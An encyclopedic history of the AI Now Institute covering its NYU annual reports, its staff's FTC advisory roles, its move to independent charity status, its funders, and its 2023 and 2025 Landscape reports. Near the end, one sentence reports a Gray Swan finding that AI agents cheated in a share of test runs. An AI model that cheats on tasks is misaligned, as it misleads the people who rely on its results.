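# The AI Now Institute after New York University: how its leadership, funding and reports changed

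## The institute at NYU and its annual reports, 2016 to 2019

The AI Now Institute is a US research organisation that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017. It has operated outside the university since mid-2022, under co-executive directors Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. Its reports have changed a lot since the early years, and leaving NYU is only one possible cause.

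While at NYU, the institute was known for its annual reports, which surveyed AI's social effects and made recommendations. It published four, for the years 2016 to 2019. Each condensed a year of research papers, court cases and company scandals into one document that a legislator's aide or a reporter could use. Whittaker cited the 2018 report in her testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. The public-records news site MuckRock interviewed the institute's policy director for *AI Now report urges government, industry, and public work together*, and the Inquirer covered the 2019 recommendations in *Researchers call for harnessing, regulation of AI*. Such coverage is good evidence that the reports reached people outside universities, though only weak evidence that anyone acted on them.

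### A symposium with the White House

The institute grew out of a free one-day symposium called "AI Now", which NYU's Information Law Institute and the Obama White House held at the university's Skirball Center on 7 July 2016. According to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), the co-chairs were Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research Group. The programme covered social inequality, health, labour and ethics, and was deliberately limited to the next five to ten years. Crawford told the audience that the underlying questions were who would benefit from AI systems, who would face the risks, and "who gets to decide how these systems work".

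At the second symposium, at the MIT Media Lab, Crawford and Whittaker said that the White House science office, their partner a year earlier, was no longer actively engaged in AI policy. They ended the talk, which the institute published as *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), by announcing that they were starting a research institute in New York, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as its first partner. The institute would study bias and inclusion, labour and automation, critical infrastructure and safety, and basic rights and liberties.

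NYU celebrated the launch on 15 November 2017. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, six of the university's schools backed the institute, including law, business and engineering. Crawford and Whittaker joined the engineering faculty and kept their posts at Microsoft and Google. The advisory board included a justice of the California Supreme Court, the president of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and a Harvard computer scientist. The institute became known for its annual reports, the first two of which came out before the launch.

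### How an annual report came together

The first report began with primers on the four topics, which the organisers sent to invited experts. About 100 experts then attended a one-day closed workshop and a public programme that evening, according to the AI Now Institute's page about the event. Afterwards the organisers wrote an overview of each topic, summarised the discussion and added recommendations.

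The second report kept this sequence and drew more on published research. In *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) surveyed recent scholarship as well as the symposium's themes, paying close attention to the previous twelve months. They thanked the workshop's experts for informing the recommendations but presented the recommendations as the institute's own views, so these do not necessarily represent a consensus among the experts.

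By 2018 the institute's workshops, public symposium and written report had become somewhat separate. The symposium had moved to October and opened with what the AI Now Institute's *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability* calls the founders' "customary" talk on the year in AI. The report followed about two months later, covering the year's events and research and making numbered recommendations. The institute ran workshops on single subjects, such as the use of data in immigration enforcement, at other times of the year.

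This method covers a wide field quickly but relies heavily on the judgement of one small group, which convened the symposium, chose the year's telling events and wrote the demands. Readers can check the cases the group cites more easily than what it left out.

### 2016 and 2017: access, bias and the "black box"

The 2016 report was 25 pages long and was circulating by late September of that year. The institute addressed it to anyone who produced, used, governed or assessed AI. Boing Boing, a blog that reprinted long extracts, credited the report to the White House's National Economic Council, an understandable mistake given who had hosted the symposium.

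Much of the report concerned what researchers needed. It recommended clarifying or amending two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because both could outlaw the unauthorised testing that an outside audit of an AI system may require. Other recommendations dealt with the make-up of the field (women were 13.7 percent of attendees at a leading machine learning conference) and with giving people affected by AI systems a say in their design. The report also warned that the law might treat companies whose software manages workers as technology vendors, leaving those workers without the protection of an employer's legal obligations.

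Corporate concentration was already a concern too. According to the extracts, data and computing power cost so much that only "a handful of large actors" could create and train AI systems. The proposed answer was to invest in shared infrastructure and in access to training data, so that others could take part. This would not limit what the large actors did.

The 2017 report, published on 18 October, was about 36 pages long and had four authors and two editors. It covered labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. In its press release, the AI Now Institute (2017) addressed the report's ten recommendations to "the field of artificial intelligence", but the first was for government. In it, Campolo and colleagues wrote that core public agencies (those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education) should no longer use "black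 box" systems.

"Black box" usually means a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect, but the AI Now 2017 Report also applied the term to pre-trained models that no one had reviewed or validated, systems licensed from outside vendors, and algorithms that an agency had built itself. The report objected to these systems on due process grounds, because a person who loses a benefit or stays in jail because of a score needs some way to contest it. It argued that such systems should, at a minimum, be open to public auditing, testing and review, and subject to accountability standards.

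Read literally, the recommendation's headline is a call for agencies to stop, but the explanation under it implies that they could keep using a system that outsiders can audit. In the press release, Whittaker spoke of stopping "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness". The recommendation is best understood as a conditional halt. The condition was demanding, because the institute also said that standard methods for such testing did not yet exist. As examples of what could go wrong, the release cited journalists at ProPublica, who had found that a tool for predicting reoffending was biased against African Americans, and researchers in Pittsburgh, who had observed that a system for sorting pneumonia patients missed a major risk factor.

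The other nine recommendations were mostly about testing, research and who works in the field. Companies should test systems for bias before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Researchers should track where training data comes from and stop treating fairness as a purely technical problem. The field should publish figures on the participation of women and minorities, and the industry should hire people from outside computer science and give them authority. Ethical codes should be backed by oversight. The report also called for "more research and policy making" on AI in workplace hiring and management.

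### 2018: accountability and the case for sector regulators

Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) organised *AI Now Report 2018*, published in December, around a single problem, the "accountability gap" between those who build and profit from AI and those most likely to suffer from it. They attributed the gap to weak regulation, a highly concentrated AI sector, poor governance inside companies, the unequal position of companies and the people they serve, and the cultural distance between engineers and everyone else. The report runs to about 43 pages before its endnotes and lists ten authors on its title page. The institute's website cites the same work as Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2018), *AI Now 2018 Report*, and lists an eleventh author, Amba Kak.

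The 2018 report drew on events of that year. In March, news broke that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance programme. Google employees protested, which led workers across the industry to organise. In June, staff at Amazon, Salesforce and Microsoft asked their employers to end contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Soon afterwards, it emerged that ICE had altered its risk assessment software to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody.

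The AI Now Institute (2018) made ten recommendations to governments, researchers and industry practitioners. The first was that governments should regulate AI by giving more power to the agencies that already oversee particular sectors, so that each could audit and monitor the technology in its own domain. The institute argued that health, education, criminal justice and welfare have their own histories, rules and hazards, and that a national AI safety body or a general certification scheme would struggle to match the expertise each requires. It wanted regulation to focus more on how AI is used in a given setting than on the technology itself. Its models were the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

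The institute may have become more certain on this point after 2017, when its founders cited a computer scientist's proposal for a National Algorithm Safety Board as a welcome sign in their symposium talk. Regulation by sector is persuasive for a diagnostic tool or a sentencing score, where the harm depends on the setting. It fits the rest of the 2018 report's analysis less well, because a hospital regulator or a highway agency has little power over the concentration of the AI industry. Some of the report's other recommendations partly address this gap. One was for consumer protection agencies to apply "truth-in-advertising" law to AI products, a job that in the United States falls largely to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law.

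Several of the remaining recommendations were aimed at companies. Whittaker and colleagues returned to the black box, this time addressing vendors, who they said should waive trade secrecy claims that block the auditing of software used in government. Public buyers should insist on the waiver before signing. They also wanted companies to give employees seats on their boards, tell workers what they are building, and protect conscientious objectors, whistleblowers and staff who organise. They called for funding for litigation and labour organising as well. The title page still listed Crawford's affiliation with Microsoft and Whittaker's with Google.

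### 2019: bans, unions and the people pushing back

*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), the last annual report, was dated 12 December 2019 and was by far the largest, with 100 pages, sixteen authors and twelve recommendations. Its authors included Kak and West, who both later directed the institute; West had also been on the 2018 title page. The report was intended for policymakers, advocates and researchers. Advocates had replaced the industry practitioners addressed a year earlier, although several recommendations were still directed at companies.

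The first recommendation in the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019), which the website Explore AI Ethics excerpts, is about affect recognition. This is software that claims to detect emotion, personality or mental health, usually from a face. In 2018 the institute had asked for strict regulation of the technology and a high threshold for consent. In 2019 it asked regulators to ban the technology from important decisions about people's lives, and companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. The recommendation's examples of such decisions include job interviews, insurance prices, and assessments of patients' pain and students' performance in school.

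The AI Now 2019 Report proposed banning emotion recognition only in high-stakes decisions, and its main objection was scientific rather than ethical. If a face does not reliably reveal an inner state, better training data or fairer error rates will not fix the product, and requiring consent would only let people agree to a meaningless test. The report is slightly inconsistent about the strength of the evidence, referring to "contested scientific foundations" in the recommendation and "no sound scientific basis" in the executive summary. For facial recognition more broadly, it cited harm and surveillance and called for a moratorium in sensitive settings such as policing, schools and employment until lawmakers had studied the risks and regulated them.

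The change since 2017 is easiest to see in the recommendations on labour. The 2017 report asked for more research on workplace AI, while the 2019 report said workers should have the right to contest "exploitative and invasive" systems and to agree on workplace standards collectively, through unions. Its examples were Amazon warehouses, Uber and Instacart. It separately recommended that technology workers have the right to know what they were building and to contest harmful uses of it. The report credited community groups, workers, journalists and researchers with most of the pressure for limits on AI, and gave corporate ethics statements little credit. It also cited the "concentration of power in the AI industry" as one reason governments should make large AI providers disclose their climate impact.

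The symposium had moved in the same direction. In 2018 it closed with a panel on research and labour organising. According to the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI*, the speakers in October 2019 included Brooklyn tenants fighting facial recognition in their building, a lawyer suing the state of Michigan over faulty algorithms, and people from Amazon warehouses and gig work. The institute was then one of ten research centres at the engineering school, according to NYU Tandon's *AI Now symposium sends up a warning on harmful AI*.

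The institute turned towards corporate power and worker organising while it was still at NYU, so its later independence cannot explain the change. The loss of a willing partner in the White House and the technology workers' protests of 2018 are more likely causes, though no document shows how much each contributed. The 2019 report still includes separate recommendations on bias research, documentation of training data and the diversity of the industry.

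### 2020 and 2021: the series stops

On 15 January 2020 the institute testified to the House Oversight Committee, and on 21 February it testified to the European Parliament on predictive policing. In March it sent comments to Canada's privacy commissioner and the Australian Human Rights Commission. In September it published *Regulating Biometrics*, a collection edited by Kak, then its director of global strategy and programmes. According to Biometric Update's *Compendium of biometric case studies with a focus on laws published*, the collection has eight case studies from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, the European Union and Australia.

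On 16 December, the AI Now Institute's staff announced in a short statement, *AI in 2020* (2020), that they would not publish an annual report, "at least not right now". They wrote that it would be impossible to fit 2020 into their usual "view from above", and that the considerable effort of trying might be unproductive. They preferred to reconsider how to do research in solidarity with the people AI harms most. They also questioned the place of critique "produced within an elite university in the global north". That remark shows they were uneasy about the university setting well before the institute left it, but the statement includes no plan to leave.

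The institute's work was more spread out in 2021. In January, Noopur Raval and Kak called for essays that would challenge the familiar vocabulary of AI criticism, and in June they introduced the resulting series in *Launching 'A New AI Lexicon'* (Raval and Kak, 2021). Each contributor wrote about one word, such as "care", "surveillance" or "monopolization". In August the institute joined two other non-profits, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Government Partnership, in a study of how governments hold their own algorithms accountable. They found more than 40 policies in about 20 national and local governments, none more than three years old, according to Biometric Update's *A few governments write accountability policies to guide AI biometrics*.

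The AI Now Institute's yearly series of reports ended in December 2019, more than two years before the institute became independent. Its *Research* index, which covers September 2020 to August 2023, lists no further annual report; the next broad survey is the Landscape report of April 2023. On 5 October 2021, the institute published a critique of the proposed National AI Research Resource. Its *Publications* index files the critique as a policy brief, a short single-issue format that the institute used often after independence.

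## How leadership, funding and legal status changed after 2021

The institute became independent in stages. Three of its senior staff, Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, became advisers to the FTC in November 2021. The institute left NYU in mid-2022, but for more than three years afterwards it operated under another charity, which held its money and was legally responsible for it. It now has its own charitable status and announced a board in February 2026. It decided separately to refuse corporate money, and that decision is harder to date.

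### Three advisers for the FTC

Whittaker was the first to leave. Capacity's *Google faces dual Washington challenge as activist joins FTC* (2021) reported on 5 November that she had confirmed her new job at the FTC in a tweet and would be leaving the institute. She had left Google in 2019, after leading staff protests over a $90 million payment to an executive accused of sexual assault.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, announced all three appointments on 19 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021). All three became senior advisers on AI, and Whittaker advised Khan directly. The FTC's announcement is the best evidence of their NYU posts at the time. Whittaker was the institute's faculty director and the Minderoo Research Professor, Kak was its director of global policy, and West was a research scholar.

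They joined what the FTC called an "informal AI Strategy Group", along with Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor who became Khan's senior adviser on technology. The group was to work with the agency's technologists and policy staff and give "insight and advice on emerging technology issues". It had no authority to bring cases or write rules.

The end dates of the three appointments are not documented. Kak and West were still advisers in August 2022, when the agency rewrote their job descriptions, and Whittaker started another job that September. The group had disbanded by April 2023, according to InfluenceWatch's profile *AI Now Institute*, which cites the institute's own Landscape report from that month.

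Kak and West were working at the FTC when their institute left NYU. If the institute's later reports rely more on competition law, their time at the FTC could explain the change at least as well as leaving NYU could.

### Objections to the appointments

Some early objections were political. In the Washington Free Beacon's *FTC Appointee Was Pushed Out of Google for Political Activism*, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology industry group, accused Khan, Whittaker and another commissioner of "an obsession with using antitrust to shape progressive policy". Former colleagues of Whittaker told the same outlet that she had no formal training in AI ethics and had inflated her credentials. Szabo spoke for an industry the FTC polices, so his opposition is unsurprising. The complaint about credentials is more specific, but its weight depends on how much technical training a policy adviser needs.

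A more substantial objection concerned the FTC's use of outside experts. On 1 August 2022 the agency's inspector general issued an audit of its unpaid consultants. The auditors found that the programme had no comprehensive system of controls and that the FTC recruited people without a uniform or transparent process, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022). They recommended written limits on each consultant's work, individual agreements and standard recruitment. The FTC had nine such consultants and experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022). The practice had begun late in the Trump administration, and Khan expanded it in 2021.

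Eight Republican senators wrote to Khan on 18 August to ask whether the FTC had advertised the positions, whether the consultants had seen confidential information, and why so many of them worked in the office that develops the agency's long-range policy (Senator Lee's office, 2022). They quoted the inspector general's warning that some job descriptions came close to a policy role that only federal employees may perform. The senators did not name Whittaker, Kak or West in the letter.

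Replying for the FTC, Khan conceded some of the facts but denied any breach. The agency had not advertised the positions. Its staff had approached people known for their expertise in subjects where the agency had too little of its own, including AI. The consultants saw confidential information when their work required it, after signing nondisclosure agreements, disclosing their finances and taking ethics training. They wrote memos, summarised technical research for teams working on cases, and could question engineers at the companies concerned. Khan maintained that they gave advice and did not decide policy, but said the FTC would revise its manual to set out what consultants may do.

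After a Senate hearing on 20 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether the FTC should hire consultants who worked in the industry it regulates. Khan (2022) answered in *Questions for the Record* that federal ethics law also bars consultants from taking a substantial part in matters that directly affect their own finances or those of an organisation that employs them. House Republicans were not satisfied and requested documents in October, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022).

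Kak and West were probably among the unpaid consultants. Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups*, from late 2023, quotes their amended job descriptions, which refer to supporting staff "on cases and enforcement matters". Khan's reply to the senators describes the unpaid consultants' amended duties in nearly the same words. The amendment was more likely a response to the audit, which had called for clearer written duties that same month, than the quiet extension of their work into enforcement that the article describes. Khan also told the senators that every amended description ruled out determining agency policy.

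Fox News reported that at least five people from the institute had advised the FTC, including two more staff members, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur. The group included everyone then listed on the institute's team page. Fox News also noted that the FTC adopted a policy on biometric data, such as face scans, about a month after the institute called for stricter rules in an April 2023 report. A month is a short time for an agency to prepare a policy, so any influence the institute had on it more likely came from the advisers' earlier work inside the FTC than from the report. The institute did not respond to Fox News's request for comment.

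Staff continued to move into government. In March 2024 the AI Now Institute announced that Ben Winters, a departing fellow, was joining the Justice Department's civil rights division. Another departing fellow, Anna Lenhart, was on leave from a university post to the White House science office.

### New directors, and one founder who stayed on

Whittaker did not return to run the institute. In *A Message from Signal's New President*, posted on 6 September 2022, she wrote that she would become president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, on 12 September. The position was new, and she had been on Signal's board since 2020. The institute still listed her as chief adviser in November 2026.

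There is no record of when Kate Crawford, the other founder, gave up her active role. An undated biography, Stanford HAI's *Kate Crawford*, calls her the institute's co-director. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kate Crawford*, written after her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*, says only that she co-founded it. In June 2024, InfluenceWatch described her as no longer actively affiliated. She may have stepped back well before then, since the FTC's November 2021 announcement names Whittaker as faculty director and does not mention Crawford. Crawford is now a research professor at the University of Southern California and still works at Microsoft Research.

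Kak became executive director in 2022, and West was managing director in April 2023. According to a March 2024 staff notice, they would "continue to lead the Institute as co-Executive Directors", so they began sharing the title within the preceding eleven months. InfluenceWatch dates West's joint title to August 2018, but this cannot be right, because she was a research scholar when the FTC appointed her three years later. August 2018 may be when she joined the institute.

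Both directors had worked at the institute before leading it, and their backgrounds differed from the founders'. Kak studied law and social science at Oxford and worked on network neutrality and data privacy at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. West has a doctorate in communication and studies the history and political economy of the technology industry, so her work already reflected an interest in corporate power before she became a director.

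### From university institute to charity

The AI Now Institute dates its independence to mid-2022 but gives no reason for leaving NYU. In December 2020, its staff had expressed unease about working inside an elite university, which may have contributed. The loss of faculty leadership is another plausible cause. Both founders were NYU faculty, whereas Kak and West held staff and research posts. Once Whittaker left for the FTC, the institute had no faculty director, and university institutes usually need one.

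When the institute left New York University, it became a project of Aspiration, a technology non-profit in San Francisco, rather than a separate charity. Aspiration acted as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives grants for a project and takes legal responsibility for it, so the project can raise tax-exempt money before it has charitable status of its own. The arrangement is common, and Aspiration has hosted several other research groups.

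Preparations seem to have begun before mid-2022. A $170,000 Ford Foundation grant, *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research*, ran from March 2022. The foundation lists the grant under Aspiration, so a major funder was already supporting the institute outside the university that spring, while Kak and West were at the FTC.

According to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, which compiles registry data on US non-profits, the institute's own legal entity, AI Now Institute Inc., received tax-exempt status as a public charity in June 2025. In November 2025 the institute still described itself as "fiscally sponsored by Aspiration", so the change of status and the move away from Aspiration may have been months apart. By November 2026 it described itself as a 501(c)(3) organisation, the usual category for US charities, and no longer mentioned a sponsor.

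The AI Now Institute also announced a board of directors, in a notice listed on its announcements page under 27 February 2026. The members are Lucy Suchman, who studies AI and warfare and had been the institute's faculty adviser; Karen Hao, a journalist who covers AI companies; and Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work. They have more responsibility than the 2017 advisory board did, because a board of directors oversees the executives and is responsible for the charity's finances. The institute called all three "longstanding advisors and supporters", so they know its work well but are less likely than outsiders to challenge it.

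The institute's total income is still unknown. US charities report income and senior salaries on an annual tax return, Form 990, but Holdings has none for the new corporation. The best evidence for the years under Aspiration is the grants that foundations reported in their own returns.

### Who paid before and after

In the NYU years the institute took money from both foundations and companies. InfluenceWatch, citing the institute's website, lists its past funders, without amounts or dates, as the MacArthur, Sloan, Robert Wood Johnson and Minderoo foundations, Pivotal Ventures, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Microsoft Research and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory, records a $1.5 million grant dated 2017 from Luminate, a foundation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The entry appears twice, possibly by mistake.

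The corporate gifts came from Microsoft and a Google subsidiary, and those two companies also employed the founders. This is the main reason critics said the early institute was too close to the industry it studied. The annual reports criticized both companies, and Whittaker led protests while she still worked at Google, which is some evidence against that view. The gifts could still have affected which subjects the institute chose or how far its recommendations went, but this is difficult to test without knowing their amounts or dates.

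The institute now refuses corporate donations, including from technology companies. Its website mentions this in the same sentence as the move out of NYU, but the two may have been separate decisions, since university institutes and independent charities can both choose whether to accept corporate gifts. The gifts from Microsoft Research and DeepMind are undated, so they may have ended well before 2022.

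After the move, the institute's known funding came from a few foundations. The table adds up the grants to Aspiration that were marked for the institute, as listed in Grantable's *Aspiration*, which draws on the foundations' tax returns.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Society (two related foundations) | $400,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 |
| Ford Foundation | $300,000 | $275,000 | $575,000 |
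| Omidyar Network | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Mozilla Foundation | none listed | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| All four | $800,000 | $785,000 | $1,585,000 |

Open Society, Ford and Omidyar provided about 93 percent of this money. The listing is incomplete, so the total may be higher. For example, Luminate gave Aspiration $756,000 in 2021 and 2022, but Grantable does not show which projects received it.

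The purpose of the Ford Foundation's support also changed. Its 2022 grant was for research on "the ethical use and regulation" of AI. The next, approved in March 2023, was for research on "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry" and for policy recommendations. The institute had been writing about concentration since 2016, so Ford did not introduce the subject. But the new wording suggests that by early 2023 both organizations saw corporate power as the institute's main focus. It is unknown which of them proposed the wording.

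The institute received larger grants after gaining its own charitable status. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation, which had also funded the institute when it was at NYU, awarded it $2 million to expand its work on national security and AI. This was more than all the grants in the table combined. In May the institute received another $500,000 for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. That money came from Humanity AI, a pooled fund whose ten founding partners include Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The institute's team page listed 14 people in November 2025 and 21 a year later, counting advisers and fellows.

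Conservative critics argue that the institute now depends on a few like-minded donors. Fox News reported that Open Society, Ford and Omidyar had also funded other groups whose staff joined or advised Khan's FTC. InfluenceWatch cites a Daily Wire article that describes the institute as part of Omidyar's wider effort to "reimagine capitalism" and to get allies into regulatory agencies. A spokesperson for Open Society told Fox News that its grantees speak for people Washington usually leaves out.

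The grant figures support the first part of this criticism. Open Society and Ford each provided more than a third of the institute's known income for 2023 and 2024. The institute also took money from Omidyar, whose fortune was made in technology, even though it refuses corporate donations. The claim that donors placed people at the FTC is weaker. Khan says agency staff approached the experts, and having the same funders is not evidence that anyone arranged the appointments.

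The institute responds that its funders do not "dictate our areas of research or influence our findings and recommendations". It adds that its grants are "in general" not tied to specific projects, but Mozilla's 2024 grant was for research on AI business models and a policy tracker, and MacArthur's $2 million is for work on national security. Such grants can influence what the institute studies, but neither Fox News nor InfluenceWatch cites a case in which a funder changed a finding.

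## The Landscape reports of 2023 and 2025

The AI Now Institute has published two Landscape reports since leaving NYU, on 11 April 2023 and 3 June 2025. Its earlier annual reports surveyed a year of events and made recommendations on many subjects. A Landscape report starts from the question of who holds power over AI. It sorts the policies already under discussion into those that would reduce that power and those that allies should drop, then sets out a strategy for campaigners as well as lawmakers. The institute did not announce a new series, and the cover of the 2023 report calls it "our latest annual report", although the previous one had come out more than three years earlier.

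### Confronting Tech Power

*Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) argued that AI depends on resources that a handful of large technology firms own. It identified three advantages these firms have. Those that already track what people do online have the best data for building consumer products. A few also own the data centres that large models need. The US government increasingly treats these firms as strategic assets in a contest with China, so it is more willing to support them and slower to restrain them.

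Each advantage helps a firm keep the others. Income from products that collect data pays for data centres, and start-ups that cannot afford their own have to rent from owners, who can then set the terms. The report cites a March 2023 news story that Microsoft had threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers building rivals to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model. If a legislature proposes to limit data collection or break up a firm, the firm's defenders can argue that doing so would help China.

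The report's cost figures are weak evidence for its argument. Kak and Myers West put the cost of running ChatGPT at $3 million a month and the cost of training PaLM, a Google language model, at $20 million. A well-funded start-up could afford either sum, and the first comes from a tweet whose author called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The report's stronger evidence was that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Microsoft's partner OpenAI had built most of the large models.

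The report has four strategic priorities. The first is to make companies show that their systems do no harm, instead of leaving regulators, journalists and researchers to find the harm afterwards. The report compares AI to finance, where one firm's decisions can damage the whole economy in ways that are hard to predict, and to food and medicine, where sellers already have to show that they comply with the law.

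The second priority is to coordinate policy areas, because a measure that serves one aim can damage another. Google promoted its Privacy Sandbox as a privacy measure, but the authors expected it to strengthen Google, which could still collect data directly from its users while its competitors lost access. The third is to notice when industry has taken over a policy and weakened it. The fourth is to use means other than legislation, such as union organising and shareholder pressure. For example, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, used shareholder proposals to seek a ban on Microsoft's sales of facial recognition to governments.

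The third priority explains why Kak and Myers West distrusted audits. When campaigners called for bans on facial recognition, several companies announced that they supported regulation, but the rules they backed were weak. Washington state passed a law with Microsoft's support that required audits and consultation, while many advocates wanted to stop the police using the technology at all. Kak and Myers West concluded more generally that an outside audit makes someone other than the company responsible for finding faults. Firms were already selling algorithmic audits without agreed standards, and proposals for audits were crowding out proposals for bans. Kak and Myers West thought audits could be useful alongside firm prohibitions, but they wanted governments to stop treating them as the main response.

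The 2023 Landscape report's position on auditing is one of the clearest breaks with the NYU years, when the institute promoted outside audits. Independence from the university is probably not the main reason for the change. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who wrote the report, point to how companies had responded to calls for bans, and say more generally that working in government clarified their agenda. ChatGPT came out during their last month at the FTC, so they left at about the end of 2022. The report followed roughly four months later. It calls on Congress to pass a full package of antitrust bills and on regulators to block mergers that add to a firm's data.

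### Artificial Power

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) extended this diagnosis to government services, workplaces and the electricity grid. Its first chapter, "AI's False Gods", begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Brennan, Kak and Myers West argue that the term is vague enough for companies to justify almost any cost with it. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. They also cite a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of AI, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a reasonable check on company promises, but it measures opinion about only one route to a disputed goal, and systems could become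 very powerful without meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

The rest of the chapter is about money and politics. Seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, so a collapse in AI would hurt the whole stock market. The report predicts that this will increase pressure for public support. Competition with China gives companies a reason to ask for subsidies as well as light regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the report calls a minor safety provision.

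The second chapter, "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", argues that the largest firms gain whether or not AI is profitable. Successful start-ups pay them for computing. Microsoft was due 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, on top of the more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI spent on Microsoft's services. If demand for AI collapses, the firms can reuse some data centres for other purposes, though the authors concede that this is harder with those built specifically for AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend $300 billion on data centres and AI infrastructure in 2025.

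The public bears part of the risk through electricity bills and tax breaks. In Indiana, a utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would pay $492.6 million a year for electricity. The state can exempt data centres from its 7 percent sales tax for up to fifty years, which would mean forgoing more than $1.7 billion in tax on that electricity. The state loses this money only if the company would have built there anyway. As evidence that companies would, Brennan and colleagues quote the Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites, who could not think of a site chosen because of tax incentives. But they also report that Meta's project in Louisiana was a "non-starter" without a tax exemption.

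The third chapter, "Consulting the Record", collects cases of AI in use:

- Hundreds of hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a medical records company. Epic advertised it as 80 percent accurate, but University of Michigan researchers measured 63 percent.
- The state of Michigan spent $47 million on a system that accused more than 60,000 residents of benefit fraud. About 70 percent of its determinations were wrong.
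- A US Senate investigation found in 2024 that Amazon's warehouse workers were almost twice as likely to be injured as workers in other warehouses, and blamed quotas set by algorithm.

These cases support the claim that institutions often use AI on people who have little chance to contest it. They are weaker evidence of what newer models can do, since the sepsis and fraud tools were in use years before ChatGPT.

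The last chapter, "A Roadmap for Action", advises allies to campaign on things people feel directly, such as electricity bills, cuts to public services, and prices and wages set by algorithm. It also calls for worker organising, for "zero-trust" rules that do not rely on companies' assurances, for closer links between AI policy and work on privacy, competition and national security, and for public research that need not centre on AI. Some of its proposals are drastic, such as barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and making companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. The section on workers has the best evidence that such campaigns can succeed. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare company, stopped the rollout of software that underestimated how ill patients were, and won a committee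 to oversee it.

### The 2025 claims in late 2026

Much of what *Artificial Power* says about AI capabilities is now out of date. It cites scholars who argue that large models cannot create and only recombine what people have made. It dismisses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a test of a narrow ability to answer closed questions. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991 (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The report also calls OpenAI's web-browsing agent largely unsuccessful, but agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Its claim that AI fails "at even basic tasks" was already weakly supported in 2025, because the paper cited for it in the executive summary dates from 2022, before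 ChatGPT.

Later evidence better supports their doubt that test scores measure useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its staff on any task drawn from its own work. Reliability also varies widely. Gray Swan (December 2026) tested AI agents for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and found that the best model cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and the worst in 62.8 percent.

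The authors also say AI has advanced through more data and computing power, with little new science. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disagrees. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains. He still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the argument about who owns the data centres still holds.

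Brennan and colleagues wrote that no profitable uses existed "or are even on the horizon". They compared OpenAI's $5 billion loss with its $300 billion valuation, and Anthropic's $5.6 billion of spending with its $61.5 billion valuation. A company can lose money and still have revenue. OpenAI now sells personal agents to subscribers for $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). These subscriptions do not prove that OpenAI is profitable, so the doubt about profit stands. Brennan and colleagues were also certain that AI was a bubble, but data centre construction, at least, has not collapsed. Goldman Sachs estimated that it was supporting 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

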